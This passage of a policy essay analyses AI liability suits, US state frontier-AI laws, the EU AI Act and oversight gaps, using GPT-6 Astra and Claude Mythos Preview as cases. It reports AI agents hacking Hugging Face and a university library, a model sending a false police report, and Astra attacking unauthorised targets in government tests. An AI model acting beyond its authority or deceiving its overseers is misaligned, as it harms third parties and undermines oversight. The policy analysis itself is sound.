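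### Using the developers' own warnings

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on statements by the defendants' leaders. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites the insurance passage from a version of the prospectus that Anthropic had filed two days earlier. The groups agree with the defendants, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

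These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, which can matter a great deal to liability. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was harmful. The statements are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Amodei's 25% estimate was about the future of AI as a whole, not the next Claude model, and Altman made his remark before OpenAI had released anything.

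The incidents in the complaint are more persuasive. Besides the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian portal, the groups cite a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police and an attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack a university's digital library. None of these incidents killed anyone, but they show models affecting people who had no dealings with the developer.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, reports that the nonprofits want the court to forbid the companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of the day of the suit. They also want to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of control problems substantial but the case for this order considerably harder to make. He objects that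 the nonprofits treat a system that isn't fully understood as one that can't be controlled, though people manage the risks of drugs they don't fully understand.

The freeze would also address only part of the hospital patient's complaint. She is already at risk from models that criminals can use today, and the order as Hetzscholdt describes it would leave those models on sale. It could even block a safer replacement if that replacement were also more capable. But it would stop the risk from growing, which a warning can't do.

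### How the companies might answer

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no ruling or formal response by 13 November. The companies could argue that the charities' spending was voluntary, that most of the harm is speculative, and that the legislature should decide whether to halt an industry. California judges sometimes decline unfair competition cases that would require them to run complicated economic policy. A judge would also have to define "more capable", and an order against five American companies wouldn't bind a rival in China.

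The point about the legislature is the best of these, because the freeze would affect everyone who might gain from better models, and few of them would be in court. But a judge who refuses to order the freeze for that reason does not authorise the risk, just as Congress did not authorise it by passing no law.

Survivors of a 2025 shooting by a ChatGPT user at Florida State University and relatives of victims have sued OpenAI. In October, the company argued that a chatbot isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because manufacturers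 are often strictly liable for defects. If it is a service, victims will more likely have to prove negligence.

### The state suits

The law lets attorneys general, unlike the charities, sue in the public's name. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability would partly address the problem of a company that can't pay, because executives would risk their own money, though Altman couldn't cover $100 billion either. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that Florida also asks for a finding that OpenAI breached a duty of care to the state's consumers, a group that excludes most third parties.

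The parties first fought over which court should hear the case. Florida called OpenAI's arguments for a federal court "frivolous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). On 28 September the state asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and would keep minors off ChatGPT.

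*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes Florida's claim that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such an order: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can favour a rule for everyone without agreeing to be the only one bound by it. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI's spokesman made this point in reply, saying that policies should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". He also said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

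On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their attorneys general come from both parties. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* describes claims that the company misled people about safety, coached users to harm themselves or others, and created a public nuisance. The states want penalties and damages. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of their demands would also restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

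Most of this protects users, particularly children. Third parties are involved in the claims about mass shootings and the hacking agents mentioned in the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Unlike the damages claims, which make a victim prove something afterwards, the demand about self-improving models would usefully make the developer prove something before it goes ahead.

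Developers can also be sued for slowing development. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm their paying subscribers, according to ABC 10 News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, whatever their motives. A company can still pause alone, but it then loses customers to competitors that continue.

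### Whether candour gets punished

The November complaint bears out Anthropic's worry that plaintiffs would use its statements about risk in court. In response, executives may stop giving probabilities in interviews, and engineers may stop writing down their worries. Companies may also avoid making safety pledges, because plaintiffs can accuse them of breaking them. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an earlier plaintiff in Hawaii complained that OpenAI had dropped a pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research.

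Companies can also face legal trouble for saying too little about a danger. Florida's main complaint is that OpenAI told people ChatGPT was safe, so more warnings might have helped OpenAI in that case. Investors can sue a company that played down a danger in its prospectus. Before Anthropic's filing became public, The State of AI, a small news site, pointed out that one of the company's own senior safety researchers had spoken openly about catastrophe, and suggested that contradicting him in the filing might expose Anthropic to more trouble than agreeing with him. But these legal risks encourage warnings to customers and shareholders, and a vague warning is enough to address most of the risks, so they give a company little reason to publish the numerical estimate of risk that a patient would want before consenting to treatment.

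American law has eased this conflict elsewhere by limiting the evidence plaintiffs can use. If a shop repairs a broken step after a customer falls, her lawyer generally can't cite the repair as proof that the shop was careless, because otherwise shops might leave steps broken. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of damages suits but lets lawyers use the underlying facts. A legislature could give similar protection to a developer's published risk estimates, as long as the developer remained liable for the harm and victims could still get the records of what happened.

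Strict liability would also help, because a developer would have to pay for the harm even if it wasn't careless and didn't know of the danger. A frank memo can lose a developer the case when liability depends on carelessness or knowledge, but it would matter much less under strict liability. The developer would also save money by finding a fault before it causes an outage. Punitive damages would bring back some of the problem, because juries award them partly for what a company knew. Weil's version avoids this to some extent by basing the award on the size of the risk, so a developer couldn't escape punitive damages by avoiding learning about it.

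## What oversight a disclosure and monitoring regime would need

Whether a developer meets Premise 4, that it discloses the risk and monitors the system, depends on how much disclosure and monitoring is enough. A company could publish one vague page, pay one person to read alerts, and claim to meet the premise. Somebody has to decide what is enough, and the choice of who decides matters a lot to the patients in the hospital example. At present the developer usually judges its own precautions until they fail, and courts mostly judge them only afterward.

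The company knows its model best, so its opinion is worth having. But it also earns money from the release, so it shouldn't approve the release itself, just as a surgeon can't approve his own trial of a pig kidney and a rocket company can't license its own launch.

### Seven requirements

For people who never agreed to the risk, an adequate regime would need at least the following:

1. A risk limit set by someone other than the developer. Otherwise the company decides how much danger to strangers its own revenue is worth.
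2. Independent review before release, which can catch a mistake before anyone gets hurt.
3. Disclosure to a body able to refuse. A patient can't say no to a release, but a regulator could say it for her.
4. Outside access for evaluators. Reviewers who can't test the model or see the company's records can only check its summary.
5. Incident reporting with deadlines and notice to victims. A hospital can't fix a hole in its network that it doesn't know about.
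6. Authority to stop a deployment, held by somebody who doesn't lose sales by using it.
7. Funds for redress, such as compulsory insurance, which still pay if the developer goes bankrupt.

Disclosure to a body that can refuse a deployment does the most to repair the argument from disclosure, because the developer then has to ask for permission and wait for an answer. It would also weaken the patients' complaint that they are at the developer's mercy. But a regulator without good information would be guessing, so the power to refuse is of little use without review and access. Redress doesn't prevent an outage, but it is still needed because the other safeguards will sometimes fail.

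A release could meet all seven and still be wrong, since regulators make mistakes too.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the largest models. The main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, but its biggest duties don't apply until 2028.

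All three require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model, and the state can fine it for misleading statements. These duties are binding but mostly concern disclosure. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The summary, which can be a system card, is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the developer need not publish it in advance.

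The hospital outage might not qualify as a catastrophe. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) puts it at fifty.) The 50 deaths in the example fall one short, so one more death or serious injury would be enough. A cyberattack, however, counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal directs the model step by step, the outage probably falls outside the definition however many people die, unless the model has also escaped somebody's control.

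California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026 and told Australia on 10 September. A 72-hour deadline would have passed by 15 August, and a 15-day deadline by 27 August.

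But the Hugging Face breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The breach might fit that part, but lawyers could dispute it. These definitions therefore leave out many near misses.

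None of the three laws requires a developer to notify the victims. The reports are confidential, and the public gets an anonymised annual summary. Secrecy makes sense while a security hole is still open, but the hospital should still be told. Other American laws fill only part of the gap. CNA reported in September 2026 that there was no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hadn't yet caused concrete harm. All 50 states require companies to tell people about breaches that expose certain personal data, and listed companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident they judge material to investors. A patient would often have a legal right to learn that somebody had copied her records, but not that an AI agent had nearly shut down her ventilator.

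Illinois goes further than the others by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid taking notes. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, but not whether the model is safe enough to release. A developer could therefore pass by fully complying with a weak framework.

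From 2027, Illinois will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement contains names, addresses and owners, not risks. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, while Anthropic took in about $1,040 a second in the first half of 2026. More serious violations carry a fine of up to $1 million the first time, which is about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at that rate.

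Lawmakers have considered stronger rules. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Willkie, 2025). The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, is closer to California's law, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. It also dropped the third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before launch. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes SB 53, the law California later adopted, as taking a "transparency-first approach" instead.

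An Illinois senator introduced a bill in February that would write something close to the argument from disclosure into law. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report wouldn't be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. If a patient died through ordinary carelessness, the family would get nothing from a developer that had published both documents. By contrast, SB 53 and SB 315 leave victims' existing remedies in place, though neither gives them a new right to sue.

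### What the European Union can do

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, is the only one of these instruments under which an official can order a model off the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and, under Article 93, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

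A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it send the Commission a report on each new model by the time they release it, and normally have outside evaluators test it. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find qualified evaluators. They must file initial incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The code treats help with large cyberattacks as a serious risk even when a human is in charge, so it covers the hospital example better than the American laws do.

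The code still lets each company define which risks are acceptable, as long as it can justify its criteria. The Commission also doesn't license releases, so a developer can put a model on sale while officials are still reading the report. The Commission then has to build a case for restricting it. This power is real, but the Commission can normally use it only after release, and a restriction protects people outside the EU only if the company withdraws the model worldwide.

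### The accord and the companies' own promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

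The outside auditor is the most promising part, but the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can pick its own, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to wait for the auditor's opinion before release. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with Trump's June order, which set up a scheme, also voluntary, for the government to examine frontier models before their public release.

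Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific promise earlier in September. In an essay calling for slower progress, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company would have much better access, because they could see failed tests and messages raising concerns that never reach a system card. But the company could still ignore their findings or withdraw its pledge.

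Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over competitors. Instead, the company publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

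That may be right about a company acting alone. But for a patient, the old pledge worked a little like a risk limit, whereas a risk report only describes the danger. Admittedly, the developer set that limit itself and could drop it once it became burdensome, so it was never strong protection. California's law has a similar weakness. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it may change the framework first and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

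### Where each instrument stands

In the table, "binding" means the law requires it, "voluntary" means the company has promised it or may choose it, and "disclosure only" means the company just has to report whether it happened.

| Requirement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | White House accord | Evaluator pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit set by others | No | No | No | No | No | No |
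| Independent review before release | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Voluntary, under the code | Voluntary, with no set timing | Voluntary, if evaluators see the model in time |
| Disclosure to a body able to refuse | No | No | No | Partly: officials can restrict a model but don't approve releases | No | No |
| Outside access | No | No | Binding for auditors from 2028 | Binding, if the Commission asks | Voluntary | Voluntary |
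| Incident deadlines and notice to victims | Binding, 15 days; no notice to victims | Binding, 72 hours; no notice to victims | Binding, 72 hours; no notice to victims | Binding, with deadlines in the code; no notice to victims | No | No |
| Authority to stop a deployment | No | No | No | Binding, within the EU | No | No |
| Funds for redress | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Two rows are empty because nobody outside the companies has set a limit on the risk or required them to set money aside for victims. A new EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, will make it easier for people injured by faulty software to claim compensation, but it doesn't create a fund.

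### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test because the company itself rated the model Critical for hacking, the top level of its danger scale. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and two days later began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

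OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, decided that Astra met it, and decided that its safeguards were good enough to release the model anyway. No outside body had set a limit on Astra's risk. OpenAI might well have met a sensible limit, but nobody can tell without an estimate of the risk.

The British government's AI Security Institute independently tested a version of Astra before release, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out a complete simulated attack, unasked, on targets it had no permission to touch in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The figure might be much lower with the filters on. The institute reported these results on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, which was too late for a hospital to prepare or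 a citizen to object beforehand.

The institute also depended on OpenAI for access, and it had no power to stop the release if it disliked what it found. No American regulator had that power either. The Commission could have restricted Astra in Europe, but OpenAI didn't need its approval before the release.

Suppose a criminal gets past Astra's safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital, and ten patients die. OpenAI probably wouldn't have to report the attack under California's law, because a person directed it and fewer than 51 people were hurt. OpenAI also wouldn't have to tell the hospital that Astra was involved. The patients' families could sue if they found out, but there is no fund to compensate them.

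OpenAI can cut off access quickly, because Astra runs on servers that OpenAI controls or can reach through its partners. It also shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. That is to the company's credit, and a staged release is much better than putting everything online at once. Still, a patient's safety depended on OpenAI's judgement at nearly every step, and little would have stopped its managers from deciding differently if they had been more worried about a competitor that month.

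### Mythos Preview, and models anyone can download

Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The model could find unknown security flaws, some of them decades old, in every major operating system and web browser. Julie Guirado explains in Persuasion that Anthropic hadn't set out to give it this ability. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to partners, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so they could repair the flaws.

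Restricting access to Mythos protected third parties in a way that a warning can't. A hospital that has never heard of Mythos is safer once it installs Apple's or Cisco's fixes for the software it uses. Limiting access also reduces the number of possible attackers, although unauthorised users got in within weeks.

Guirado complains that no independent body evaluated Mythos Preview. That seems too strong, because METR measured an early version in March, but METR couldn't have blocked the release. By the seven requirements, Mythos Preview does little better than Astra on outside authority, although its release was safer. A cautious company can protect people without a regulator, but those people would have had no recourse if Anthropic had chosen to sell the model to everyone.

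Both companies kept the option of changing their minds. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that option and most of its ability to monitor the model, so an order to stop or a deadline for reporting incidents would achieve much less. Any review or refusal would have to come before release. A source of compensation for victims would also matter more, since the developer might be a small company that earns nothing from the copies.

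The three state laws barely distinguish between developers that publish their model weights and those that keep them on their own servers. The laws require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft, but otherwise impose roughly the same disclosure duties on both groups.

### What Congress is considering

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would fill some of the gaps. It would create an under secretary of commerce who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that an earlier draft required audits every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems,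 and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Developers would find a daily penalty of that size much harder to ignore than a single fine.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage over a year would hardly count as imminent. The power is for emergencies, and most releases would go ahead without anybody's approval.

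Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Companies that publish their models' weights may find it hard to meet that requirement if it is read literally. Two other proposals would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

It's unclear what Congress will pass. The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the federal rules were weaker, third parties could be worse off. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only less stringent state laws, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.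 Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final law.

### The case against licensing

A regulator that could refuse releases would amount to a licensing system, and there are serious objections to one. It would slow useful work, including defensive work. While officials study a model that finds security flaws, hospitals keep running software with those flaws, and criminals may be using another tool to find them.

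How much this matters depends on how long the review takes and what it catches. Take the version of the hospital example in which the model prevents 0.2 deaths a year and causes 0.05. Each month of delay then costs

(0.2 − 0.05) / 12 = 0.0125 expected lives.

Now suppose again that there is a 1% chance that the developer has badly misjudged the model, and that the true chance of an outage is 1 in 10 a year. If the model stays on sale for two years, that possibility accounts for

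0.01 × 1/10 × 50 × 2 = 0.1 expected deaths.

A one-month review is therefore worth the delay if it would catch and correct such a mistake at least one time in eight. An eight-month review would have to catch it every time to break even. If the model would prevent two deaths a year instead of 0.2, even a perfect one-month review would lead to more deaths through delay than it prevented. So the objection is right about slow reviews and about very beneficial models.

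A regulator could reduce this drawback by letting defenders use the model during the review, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It would have to choose the defenders carefully, because it might favor organizations like Apple and JPMorgan Chase, which were on Anthropic's list and already have large security teams. A rural hospital that needs the help more would probably have to wait for another organization to release an update.

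Licensing may also favour big companies such as Anthropic, which can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. The state laws protect start-ups by putting most duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but a smaller company's model could also shut down a hospital and harm its patients. California's legislature acknowledged this risk in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation. A better rule would depend on what the model can do, with public money to pay for small companies' reviews. Even then, waiting for approval would hurt a start-up more than it would hurt Google.

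A regulator can also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This is a danger even at the FAA, whose launch limits are a good example of independent standards. The agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI companies would have similar advantages over a regulator, since they know more and pay more. Auditors have an even simpler problem, because a company they criticise this year can hire someone else next year. SB 315 forbids paying for a particular result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

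There is good evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Illinois already charges developers a share of the cost of running its law, so it could pay for auditors the same way. However, AI risks are harder to audit than pollution, because a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody has a reliable way to measure whether the risk of a hospital outage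 is "low".

The most practical objection is that there aren't enough people who could do the reviewing. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* cites Scott Wisor, a supporter of SB 315, who says it's broadly expected that developers could hire the Big Four accounting firms. Accountants can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but judging whether those procedures would stop a model from hacking a hospital takes different expertise, and many of the people who have it work for the developers. California enacted laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, which may help in time.

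The shortage is a good reason not to require a licence for every chatbot, but a much weaker reason not to review the most dangerous models, since only a few companies make them and they release only a few a year. The AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a capable team. A regulator could begin with models that their developers rate at the highest level of danger, as OpenAI did with Astra. Reviewers would also have to check the ratings, because the next developer would have a reason to rate its model one level lower.
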